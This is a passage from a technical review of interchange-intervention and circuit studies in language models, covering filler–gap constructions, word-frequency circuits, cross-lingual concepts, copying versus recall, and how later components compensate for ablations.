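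They used seven constructions, each with a matching sentence that has no gap. The last column gives how many examples they found among 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. | 308, both types |
| embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. | |
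| direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| relative clause | The boy who the man liked was… | The boy and the man liked him. | 504 |
| cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. | 20 |
| pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was… | That the man liked it… | 6 |
| topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. | 6 |

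The swap should make the model continue a sentence without a gap as if it had one. After "I know that the man liked", for example, a period should become more likely and "him" less likely. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for each layer at each word position from the filler to the verb. They measured the effect with the log odds-ratio, took the best layer for each position, and reported their main results for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model from 2023. Two larger Pythia models gave similar results.

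In the leave-one-out version, they trained the direction on 200 sentences from six constructions, along with their matching sentences, and tested it on the seventh. They also varied whether the missing object was a person or a thing. In "I know what the man built", the missing object is a thing, so the version without a gap continues with "it" instead of "him".

Their regression results let us calculate the average score in each condition.

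| Position | Construction in training, same object type | Construction left out, same object type | Construction in training, different object type | Construction left out, different object type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| noun | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| verb | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

A direction keeps 94% of its effect on a construction it was not trained on at the verb, 62% at "the", and 49% at the filler. The scores are highest at the verb, but the model is about to predict the next word there, so the direction might just favour the period over "him". The lower scores at "the" are harder to explain this way, because the model hasn't yet reached the verb whose object is missing.

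At both the filler and the verb, changing the object type reduced the effect more than changing the construction did. Linguists wouldn't expect this, since "who" and "what" leave the same kind of gap. At the verb, this may be partly because the output word also changes, from "him" to "it".

The first of the two controls is subject–verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are". The distance is similar to that in the filler–gap sentences, but these sentences differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, not in whether there is a gap. The second control contrasts verbs without an object, such as "ran" followed by a period, with verbs that take one, such as "liked" followed by "him", and it shares these output words with several of the filler–gap constructions. The filler–gap directions had significantly less effect on both controls at every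 position in the one-clause sentences.

The control with "ran" and "liked" is informative only at the verb. Before the verb, its two sentences don't differ in any way that affects the ending, so swapping activations at the earlier words should have little effect, whatever the direction represents. The verb is also where this control matters most. If the direction only favoured the period, it should have worked there too, but it worked much less well.

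### Transfer matrices and their asymmetry

To see which constructions share the most, Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction on each construction and tested it on all the others. They arranged the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training construction and a column for each test construction. They then treated the matrix as a graph with an arrow from one construction to another wherever transfer exceeded a threshold, and repeated this for many thresholds. A construction with many outgoing arrows is a good source of directions, and one with many incoming arrows is a good recipient.

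Transfer was asymmetric. Rare constructions, especially pseudo-clefts, tended to be good recipients, and common ones were slightly better sources. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop a way of handling them, then reuses it for similar rare ones. There were two exceptions. Topicalization is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common construction but transferred poorly to others. Both share few grammatical features with the rest, which would explain the exceptions if similarity matters as well as frequency. This explanation is more of a hypothesis than a result, because there were only seven constructions and two were exceptions.

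It helps to work out how much asymmetry to expect. Suppose construction B stores the variable along a direction $u$, and the direction $a$ learned on construction A is at an angle $\theta$ to it. If two B sentences differ by $d$ along $u$, the swap adds $d\cos\theta$ along $a$. The part of this that lies along $u$ is

$$d\cos^2\theta.$$

The swap has half its full effect at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60 degrees. The angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A, so transfer should be equally strong both ways. A difference in direction alone therefore can't make the matrix asymmetric.

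The scoring can make transfer look asymmetric even when the mechanism is not. Boguraev and colleagues divide each score by the direction's score on its own training construction. Suppose constructions A and B share the variable perfectly, but any successful swap scores 4 on A and 8 on B because the model is already more confident about B sentences. Transfer from A to B is then 8/4 = 2, and transfer from B to A is 4/8 = 0.5, so transfer seems to work much better into B than out of it. Dividing instead by the score of a direction trained on the test construction would give 1 in both cases.

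We can't tell how much of the published asymmetry comes from this. The finding that similar constructions transfer better to each other is more reliable, because the regression behind it uses the undivided scores and gives each test construction its own baseline. At the word "the", for instance, pairs of constructions with the same type of filler scored about 2.1 points higher than pairs with different types.

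### The limit at clause boundaries

The gap can also be in a later clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues took directions trained on one-clause sentences and tried them in both clauses of sentences like this one. The directions worked from the filler to "nurse", failed from "said" to the second "the", and slowly recovered until they clearly worked again at "liked".

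The success at the start is expected because the two kinds of sentence are identical up to "nurse", and nothing so far shows that another clause is coming. Boguraev and colleagues conclude from the later failures that models process gaps differently in main and embedded clauses. That may be right, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. In a one-clause sentence, the direction at the verb is trained to encode that the object is missing here and the sentence can end. At "said", the model has to store the filler for longer, so the same direction would be wrong there even if the model uses a single mechanism for both sentences. The recovery at "liked", where the object is missing, supports this explanation. A useful further test would apply the direction from each position in the short sentence to every position in the long one.

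### The same attention heads, but fragile directions

A residual stream direction can show that two constructions store something in the same form, but not which components write it there. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for those components with ordinary swaps, which need no training. They used the same seven constructions, but with a larger vocabulary and more varied output words. They swapped the output of each attention head and MLP block between the two sentences of a pair, and compared which components mattered in each construction.

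In Pythia-1B, attention heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out at the last word in all the filler–gap constructions (the first number is the layer, counted from zero). MLP blocks in the early layers first process the filler, then these heads move the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. The heads also stood out in 20 real sentences with embedded questions. The pattern was different in a control where the model had to link a capital city to its country across a similar distance.

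Kumon and Yanaka also examined the words "any" and "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts. For example, a sentence can start with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". Questions, conditionals and the word "only" also permit these words. The important components varied across eight such contexts. After "No", for example, information reached the last word in earlier layers. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the model has no single mechanism for these words, perhaps because the contexts differ in meaning as well as grammar.

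Neither conclusion follows directly from the comparison, because Kumon and Yanaka never copied activations from one construction into another. The three heads could carry different information in different constructions. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5, the model got better at judging filler–gap sentences, but also at other kinds of grammar, such as agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a phrase or relative clause. They suggest that the heads may handle hierarchical sentence structure in general. If so, the filler–gap constructions share a mechanism that many other sentences also use.

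The negative result doesn't rule out a shared variable, because two contexts can use different components to compute the same one, such as whether "any" is allowed at this position. To test for this, one could copy the last word's residual stream from "No student has liked" into a sentence that doesn't allow "any", then repeat the swap with a source containing "only" and compare the effects. If the same direction in the residual stream worked for both, the two contexts would share the variable even though different components compute it.

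Kumon and Yanaka's tests of DAS challenge the 2025 results more seriously. They trained directions on all but one of the constructions, as Boguraev and colleagues had done, and tested them on the remaining one. With unfamiliar words, the directions failed to generalise, whereas ordinary swaps gave much the same pattern as before. DAS did better when applied to the outputs of individual heads, but its scores still fell.

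A direction can rely on accidental features of particular words that happen to occur with a gap in the training sentences, because each vector in Pythia-1B has 2,048 coordinates and the directions were trained on at most a few hundred sentence pairs per construction. However, the test sentences had both new words and a new template, so we don't know which caused the failure. Testing new words in the old template and old words in the new one would separate the two effects.

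The comparison with ordinary swaps also puts DAS at a slight disadvantage, because an ordinary swap copies everything that differs between the two sentences and has no learned direction to overfit. The stability of ordinary swaps shows that information about the gap passes through the same places for new words, but not that the model stores it along the same direction.

I would still trust the general conclusion from 2025 that models share machinery across these constructions. Overfitting to words probably doesn't explain all of the transfer. A direction tied to "who" shouldn't have worked on clefts, where the filler is "the boy", and one tied to the period should have worked on the control with "ran" and "liked". The three heads are independent evidence that the constructions have something in common. The finer claims, about which constructions are good sources and how similarity affects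 transfer, depend on the exact directions and should be tested again with new words before anyone builds on them.

Kumon and Yanaka also provide some support for the role of frequency. The effects for the common embedded questions had nearly reached their final strength by training step 4,000 of 143,000, while those for the rare pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. The model evidently learns the common construction first, although this doesn't show that it applies what it learned to the rare one.

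### Different circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a network may process two kinds of input in the same way even if different components matter for each. The paper tests models on a task that stays the same whatever the words are. The prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word.

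They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in Pythia's training data, and added a mixed condition. For each of the five conditions, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to do the task. The search starts with all the connections and removes those that make little difference to the output. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

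In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation between circuits comes from the search. When several connections can do the same job, small differences between the prompts determine which one the search keeps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining difference matters by adding the connections found for just one band to those common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections instead raised accuracy by 1 point. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

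Transfer between bands was asymmetric here too. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words, so the asymmetry may reflect size rather than specialisation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment with subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

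The tests had an estimated 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own band. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points. These disappeared when the activations of removed connections were replaced with zeros, but in the larger models this also reduced accuracy to near chance, leaving little to compare. A small amount of specialisation is therefore still possible. The method also keeps or removes each connection at every word position at once, so it would miss a difference in where two bands use the same connection. It can detect large differences, as it did in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

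### A swap that could hardly fail

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations directly between the bands. For every pair of bands, they took 100 pairs of prompts, copied the whole residual stream vector at the last position from source to base, and counted how often the model gave the source's answer. They chose the layer where this worked best.

| Model | Layers | Layer of the swap (counted from 0) | IIA within a band | IIA between bands |
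|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 5 | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 23 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 13 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 21 | 96.8% | 97.2% |

They present the match between the last two columns as causal evidence that the representations are interchangeable. But in the first three models, the best layer is the last one, after which the model only converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next word. Swapping that vector therefore reproduces the source's output exactly, whatever the base is and however the model computed either answer. The IIA is then the model's ordinary accuracy on the source prompts, which explains why the columns are identical and why the smallest model scores so low.

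In the two larger models, two layers remain after the swap, so the result isn't guaranteed. But the vector probably holds the finished answer, since the test always counts the source's answer as correct. Swaps in the first three layers never worked, nor did swaps at any of the other positions Bayat Makou and colleagues tried. So the test can fail, but only in places the answer hasn't reached.

The swaps therefore add little to the evidence for a shared mechanism, which comes from the circuits. A better swap would target an earlier step, such as finding the place to copy from. Suppose the word to be copied is sixth in the base prompt and ninth in the source prompt. Moving a stored position from the source to the base should then make the model output the ninth word of the base, which is not the answer to either prompt.

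Even so, the circuit results show that finding different components isn't enough evidence of a different mechanism, which is another reason for caution about the negative result for "any" and "ever". Kumon and Yanaka measured the effect of every component rather than searching for one small circuit, so the differences they found are less likely to come from an arbitrary choice. They still need a test that crosses from one context to another.

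### The same concept in different languages

In translation, the output can show directly which variable a swap has transferred. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, prompts with five example translations followed by a new word to translate. In one experiment, the model had to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the base prompt, and the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt. They copied the residual stream vector at the last token from source to base, one layer at a time.

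| What the copied vector determines | Answer after the swap | Layers where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| neither the language nor the concept | "lemon" in Chinese | 0–11 |
| only the output language | "lemon" in Italian | 12–16 |
| the output language and the concept | "book" in Italian | 17–31 |
| only the concept | "book" in Chinese | none |

Swapping activations at the middle layers makes the model output "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The word combines the source prompt's language with the base prompt's concept, so the model seems to determine the output language before the concept.

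The fourth outcome never occurs because the last token already encodes the language when the concept reaches it. Dumas and colleagues therefore swapped the vector of the word being translated instead, replacing it at one layer and all later ones. Starting the swap at any layer up to about 15 made the model give "book" in Chinese. Starting at layer 16 or later had no effect because the concept had already reached the last token.

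These results don't show whether the model has one representation of "book" for all languages or separate representations that it can translate between. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same concept across several languages and inserted the average. If each language had its own incompatible representation, this should have made the translation worse. Instead, the model translated the concept better than before. The researchers found the same pattern in six other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

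The result from averaging doesn't completely rule out separate representations, because a mixture of them might still contain enough of each for the model to pick out one. But it is hard to see why mixing them would help. A shared representation would easily explain the improvement, because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to the word in one language, such as a second meaning.

### Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

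Knowing whether a new input shares a variable with familiar ones should also help us judge whether to trust the model's answer to it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by using swaps to predict which answers would be correct when the inputs changed.

In one of their five tasks, which Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca, the model says whether an amount lies between two prices. The familiar prompts use dollars, and the unfamiliar ones use lira. The model is less accurate with lira, even though the currency symbol doesn't change the correct answer.

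Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. For a new prompt, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer.
2. Copy the variable from the new prompt into several of the familiar prompts, one at a time.
3. Measure how strongly the model now gives the recorded answer on each of them, and take the average.

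A high average means that the variable produces the same answer in the familiar setting, so the model probably used it for the new prompt too. A low average suggests that the answer came from something else in the new prompt, and the method predicts that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues scored such predictions by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. On familiar inputs, methods based on causal variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, they clearly outperformed both confidence and probes trained on other activations. Overall, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

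This is the most direct evidence so far that we can learn something useful about new inputs from a shared variable. However, the test only checks whether the model uses the variable, not whether its value is right. If the model compares the lira prices incorrectly and then uses the result in the usual way, the swap will succeed even though the answer is wrong. With yes/no questions, it also helps to choose familiar prompts with the opposite answer, so that the swap can't appear to succeed when the model doesn't use the variable.

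### When a transfer fails

A transfer can fail even if the network has the variable for the second kind of input, because the variable may be at another position, in another layer or in another form.

In the translation experiments, the result depends on the layer. If Dumas and colleagues had tried only layer 14, they would have found that the language transfers between prompts but the concept doesn't, although both transfer three layers later. The right layer can also depend on the task. They mention a parallel study of factual recall in several languages that found the opposite order, with the concept before the language.

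Timing can differ even within a single task. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the prediction settles after about 15 of the 24 layers for the most common words, but only after about 22 for the rarest of the four bands. Suppose we swap the last position's vector at layer 18, between those two points. Copying from a prompt with common words into one with rare words should work, because it copies a settled prediction. In the other direction, the prediction hasn't settled yet, so the remaining layers would have to complete it by attending to the base's words, and might well produce the base's answer. The swap would then succeed in only one direction, even if the model does the same thing for both prompts, a few layers apart.

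Matching words by order alone may also lead an experimenter to compare two different steps of the computation. In the sentences with two clauses, "said" is the first verb, so it would be matched with "liked" in the short sentence, but the gap comes after the second verb.

Differences in form are harder to detect. If the network stores the variable along perpendicular directions for two kinds of input, swapping activations along a direction learned on one kind has no effect on the other. This result is correct under the definition used so far, because the two kinds don't share the variable at that site. But the network may still compute the quantity for the second kind and solve the task in the same way.

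The first check is whether swaps work within the second kind of input, using a direction trained on that kind. If they don't, the problem may be the site or the hypothesis. If they do, the next step is to try copying between different layers and positions. A 24-layer model has 576 combinations of source and base layer for one token position, so it is sensible to choose the best combination on some pairs and report its score on others.

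Training one direction on both kinds together is also worthwhile, because DAS finds one direction that works and there may be several. A direction trained only on questions might rely partly on the word "who" and fail on clefts, while another direction would have worked for both. If the joint direction does nearly as well as the separate ones on new examples of each kind, the original failure came from the choice of direction. If it does much worse, the model probably stores the information differently for the two kinds, at least at that site.

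## Successful swaps between inputs that reach a result by different routes

A swap can succeed even when the network does different things for the two inputs, because it tests how later layers use a stored value, not how the network produced it. A swap can also fail even though the network does the same thing for both inputs.

Suppose the output is $g(v, r)$, where $v$ is the value at the site and $r$ is everything else that later layers use. The network computes $v$ with a function $h_1$ for some inputs and a different function $h_2$ for others. A swap overwrites $v$, so neither function affects what happens next. If both functions store their results in the same form, every swap from this site onwards succeeds for any pair of inputs. Intervening on the high-level model doesn't reveal the difference either, because it replaces the variable's mechanism, which is the part of the hypothesis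 that describes how the network computes the variable, with a constant.

The route a model takes to a result can matter as much as the result. An answer it copies from its prompt is only as reliable as the prompt, while one it recalls from its weights depends on its training data.

### A fact to copy and a fact to recall

The prompts "Anna lives in Paris. People in Anna's city speak" and "The Colosseum is old. The river in the Colosseum's city is the" have the answers "French" and "Tiber", and both require the model to identify a city first. It can copy Paris from the first prompt, but it has to recall that the Colosseum is in Rome. Because the questions differ, swapping only the city leads to an answer that neither prompt has by itself. Inserting Rome into the first prompt should give "Italian", and inserting Paris into the second should give "Seine".

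The two routes start differently, since Paris comes from the prompt and Rome from the weights, but they may meet at some point. They could meet early, if the model adds the city to the vector of the name in the question ("Anna" or "Colosseum") and the last token gets it from there in both cases. Or they could meet only at the last token, if the model recalls Rome using the vector of "Colosseum" but copies "Paris" to the last token directly from the first sentence.

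The table shows what the Anna prompt should produce after a swap from the Colosseum prompt.

| What the experimenter swaps | Routes meet at the name | Routes meet at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| early: the part of the name's vector that holds the city | Italian | French |
| middle: the part of the last token's vector that holds the city | Italian | Italian |
| late: the last token's whole vector, once it holds the answer | Tiber | Tiber |

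Only the early swap distinguishes the two scenarios. The early swap in the opposite direction should give "Seine" if the routes meet at the name. If they don't, Anna's vector contains no city to copy, so there is no reason to expect "Seine". An experimenter who tried only the middle site could get perfect IIA in both directions and wrongly conclude that the model finds the city the same way for both inputs.

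Swapping at the wrong layer would also leave the answer at "French", so the experimenter should make the same swaps within each kind of prompt. If there are two routes, swapping the city at the name should work between a Colosseum prompt and a Louvre prompt, but not between prompts about Anna and Ben, where swapping the vector of the city's own token in the first sentence should work instead.

A swap can also be made too early. Replacing the whole vector of "Anna" with that of "Colosseum" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the prompt. The model may then recall Rome in the usual way and answer "Italian", which shows nothing about how it handles Anna.

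The remedy is a layer sweep, which repeats the swaps at every layer and relevant token. With 26 layers, 12 matched tokens and 500 pairs for each of the four combinations of source and base, this takes 624,000 runs. Searching for a subspace at every site takes much more compute.

Comparing vectors takes less computation than swapping them, but it doesn't reliably show where routes meet. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares a model's vectors for the same word in two senses, such as "bank". In three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters, the vectors were most different in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones. Yet the next-word predictions obtained from them differed most in the final layers. Similar vectors can therefore still differ in ways that affect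 the prediction.

### A network trained to use two routes

Bayat Makou and colleagues had found different circuits that did the same job for common and rare words. To check that their method would detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small networks to copy under one rule and recall under another.

Each prompt has one of two cues, six different tokens, and a query that repeats one of the six. Under the first cue, the network must answer with the token that followed the query's first occurrence. Under the second, it must ignore the six tokens and answer from a fixed table it memorised during training, which gives one answer for each of 512 possible queries. Two prompts that differ only in their cue can therefore have different correct answers.

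Of ten four-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, seven learned both rules, copying and recall. To check that the rules used separate components, the researchers replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the last three layers with their averages, then did the same for the MLP blocks. In one network, disabling attention reduced copying from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Disabling the MLP blocks reduced recall from 100% to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven networks passed this check. In the seventh, recall also depended on attention.

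The circuit comparison detected the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule scored 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. Adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other, whereas at least 81% of the corresponding benefit had carried over across the frequency bands.

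Bayat Makou and colleagues report no swaps between the two rules, but their swap test for the frequency bands would have missed the difference. That test copies the last position's whole vector, so a swap after the last layer would reproduce the source's answer. The IIA would be at least 99%, even though the routes are known to be separate.

The control includes only networks in which one route relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, so it doesn't show that the method can separate two routes that both use attention. It also doesn't show that the method would detect competing routes in a language model trained on ordinary text.

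### Swapping the inputs to the variable

A more informative swap for these networks targets what each route uses to compute the answer. The copying rule, unlike the recall rule, makes the answer depend on the token after the query's first occurrence. Replacing that token's early activations with those from another prompt should therefore change the answer only under the copying rule.

To make such predictions, the experimenter needs a high-level model of each route, with a site for every additional variable. An intervention can affect the answers to two inputs differently even when the model reaches both by the same route. In ARC's example, a model answers "yes" if at least one of two propositions is true. Making the first proposition false changes the answer if the second is also false, but not if the second is true. A single "or" computation predicts both results.

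Swapping the inputs tests an earlier part of the computation than swapping the sum, but it still doesn't show how a network computes the sum from them. Suppose one network adds X and Y, while another has memorised the sums of all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the base input has X = 1 and Y = 4, replacing X with 6 changes the sum from 5 to 10 in both networks. To tell the two networks apart, the experimenter would have to test the steps between the inputs and the sum.

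### Copying and recall in language models

Recent work suggests that language models also use partly separate routes for copying and recall. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identifies one circuit for answering from the prompt and another for answering from memory. When a model was answering from memory, multiplying by ten the strongest attention from the first circuit's heads to the prompt made it answer from the prompt instead.

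Copying a token involves both choosing it and transferring its content. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that late attention layers can copy a name without help from earlier ones, but only if they also attend to the words around it. Those words may contain the answer or only direct attention to the right name. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found can also lead to the same word in a list by different routes, and a swap made after the model has retrieved the word can't show which mechanism it used.

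Other experiments intervene on whether a model copies an answer from the prompt or recalls one. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) used prompts containing a false answer, either in a sentence about the subject of the question or in an unrelated one. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt and added multiples of it to the activations in new runs (steering). Three times the difference was enough to make the models copy, and it worked at several places in the prompt. Restoring recall required thirty times the difference, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the output less fluent. This asymmetry is consistent with two separate routes, but a change thirty times the natural difference is weak evidence about what the model does in an ordinary run.

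Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, avoided this problem by swapping values from ordinary runs. They told the model either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple, then asked for its colour. The model answers "purple" if it copies the claim in the prompt and "green" if it relies on memory. They learned a direction for each of eight layers from prompts in which the stated colour was correct, then swapped values along these directions between strong and weak wordings of a false claim.

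They report that this closed 68% of the gap between the two wordings in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. These figures add the effects of swapping in both directions, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and the average effect in one direction was 34%, 28% and 15%. Swaps along random directions in activation space had almost no effect. This is evidence that the models use this information to choose between sources, although much of the choice depends on something else.

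It is worth checking which route each prompt takes before running a swap experiment. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of 31 models, found that rewording the question alone could change the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. If the prompt states a false fact, the output shows whether the model copied that fact or recalled the true one, as in the grass example. But a model that copies a false fact may still answer from memory when the prompt states the true one, so this check doesn't establish which route the model takes on ordinary prompts.

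### Different heads behind the same vector

The routes can also differ in which components write the variable. Kumon and Yanaka point out that two constructions may use different attention heads or MLP blocks but leave similar vectors in the residual stream. Swapping those vectors, as Boguraev and colleagues did for sentences with a gap, can't detect the difference.

Suppose a network stores 5 along some direction if a sentence has a gap and 0 if it doesn't. Head A writes the 5 in questions, head B writes it in clefts, and each head writes 0 in the other construction. Every swap of the total succeeds. But if only head A's output is swapped from a question without a gap into a cleft with one, head B still supplies the 5, so the total stays at 5 and the output doesn't change as it should. Swapping head A's output from a question with a gap into a cleft without one raises the total from 0 to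 5 and succeeds. The experimenter therefore needs pairs in which the swap should lower the total as well as pairs in which it should raise it.

The two kinds of swap complement each other. In Kumon and Yanaka's results for Pythia-1B, the effect of swapping the residual stream at the last word rises sharply around layer 7, which contains two of the three heads that the constructions share. But finding different heads wouldn't establish that the mechanisms differ, as the circuits for common and rare words showed.

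Swapping along a single path gives more detail. It changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the network's inputs alone:

1. Run the network on the source and record the output $a_s$ of component A.
2. Run it on the base, where A's output is $a_b$ and a later component C reads the vector $h$ from the residual stream.
3. Give C the vector $h - a_b + a_s$ instead, while all other components that read from A still receive $a_b$.
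4. Let C's new output pass through the rest of the network as usual.

Attention also carries information between tokens, and swapping only what one token receives from another could show which route the model takes in the example with Anna. Suppose the source says that Ben lives in Rome. We can change only what the name in the question receives from the city's token, or only what the last token receives from the city's token. If the model adds the city to the name before the last token uses it, the first swap should change "French" to "Italian". If the last token copies the city directly, only the second swap should change the answer.

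The main difficulty with testing individual paths is their number. Pythia-160M, a small model, has about 11,000 connections between components, even without separating them by token position. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to find their 75 circuits. But coarser tests can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete, because they include paths that the experimenter didn't select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five word-frequency conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher if they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved.

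### When later components restore the output

The swaps described so far succeeded because the two routes had already converged by the point where the activations were swapped. A swap can also leave the output unchanged because another part of the network compensates for it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, and late MLP blocks that normally reduce the score of the most likely word reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

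McGrath and colleagues separate the direct effect of a change from its total effect. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the logit of the correct answer, and a swap removes this contribution. The direct effect is a loss of 10. If later layers add back 7, the total effect is a loss of only 3, which may not be enough to change the answer.

A swap may disrupt one route to a result without changing the output, because the model can still reach the result by another. For example, if a prompt states that the Colosseum is in Rome and then asks where it is, a swap that disrupts copying could leave the answer unchanged because the model can still recall it. An experimenter who expected the output to change may then reject a site that holds the variable. If they expected no change, the test may pass even though the two inputs have different contents at the site.

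*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three main heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose "Mary" over "John" in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. The difference between the two logits is originally 2.57, and setting the outputs of all three heads to zero changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

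This compensation is often partial and irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. It varied greatly between tokens, and the correct word's score sometimes rose after they replaced a useful head's output.

Part of the effect, possibly 30%, came from normalisation, which rescales the final vector according to its length. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15 and one head contributes 0.5 of that 15. If removing that contribution makes the vector about 2% shorter, normalisation multiplies the remaining 14.5 by about 1.02, which gives 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later head or MLP block has changed its output.

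### Backups or constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are already active before the intervention. Instead of making only a full swap, they moved the activation of a chosen neuron, or pair of neurons, gradually between its values on a true statement and a matching false one. They describe the contribution of a later component as

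$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 halfway between the two values, and −1 after a full swap.

If $c = 0$ and $\gamma = -2$, the later component normally lowers the correct answer's score by 2. Halfway through the swap it has no effect on the score, and after a full swap it raises the score by 2. An experimenter who looked only at the full swap might think the component had switched on to repair the damage, but it followed the same rule throughout.

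Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, in four models, and 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at intermediate doses fairly well. But the relationship held only between the ordinary value and the full swap. The researchers had also chosen the components for having weights that favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

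The distinction affects how we should read a weak swap result. If a later component always opposes the variable, it responds to the copied value as it would in the source's own run, so the small total effect is the site's real effect. If a backup becomes active only after the swap, the total effect understates what the site normally does. McGrath and colleagues saw attention layers take over and MLP blocks reduce their opposition, so both may happen in the same model.

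Partial swaps of different sizes can help distinguish constant opposition from a backup that switches on. With constant opposition, the effect should follow a straight line as the size of the swap increases, while a backup should do little until the signal becomes weak enough. This test takes only a few extra runs per pair, but the intermediate activations may not correspond to any real input.

### Holding backups fixed or swapping them together

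One remedy is to keep later components at their base activations during the swap, so that they can't compensate. Gong and colleagues did this for the heads their method selected, after removing the three main ones, and the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply. But the frozen components also can't pass on the copied variable, so a correct swap will fail if the variable normally reaches the output through them.

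Another remedy is to swap the main site and its backups together, but the experimenter has to find the backups first. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three to try. To avoid this search, Gong and colleagues propose measuring the effect of removing each head with and without the main heads present, then looking for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the main heads are absent.

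This procedure ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It needs just two tests for each of the remaining 141 heads, but the experimenter must already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The same procedure should be possible with swaps instead of removals, but Gong and colleagues didn't test this.

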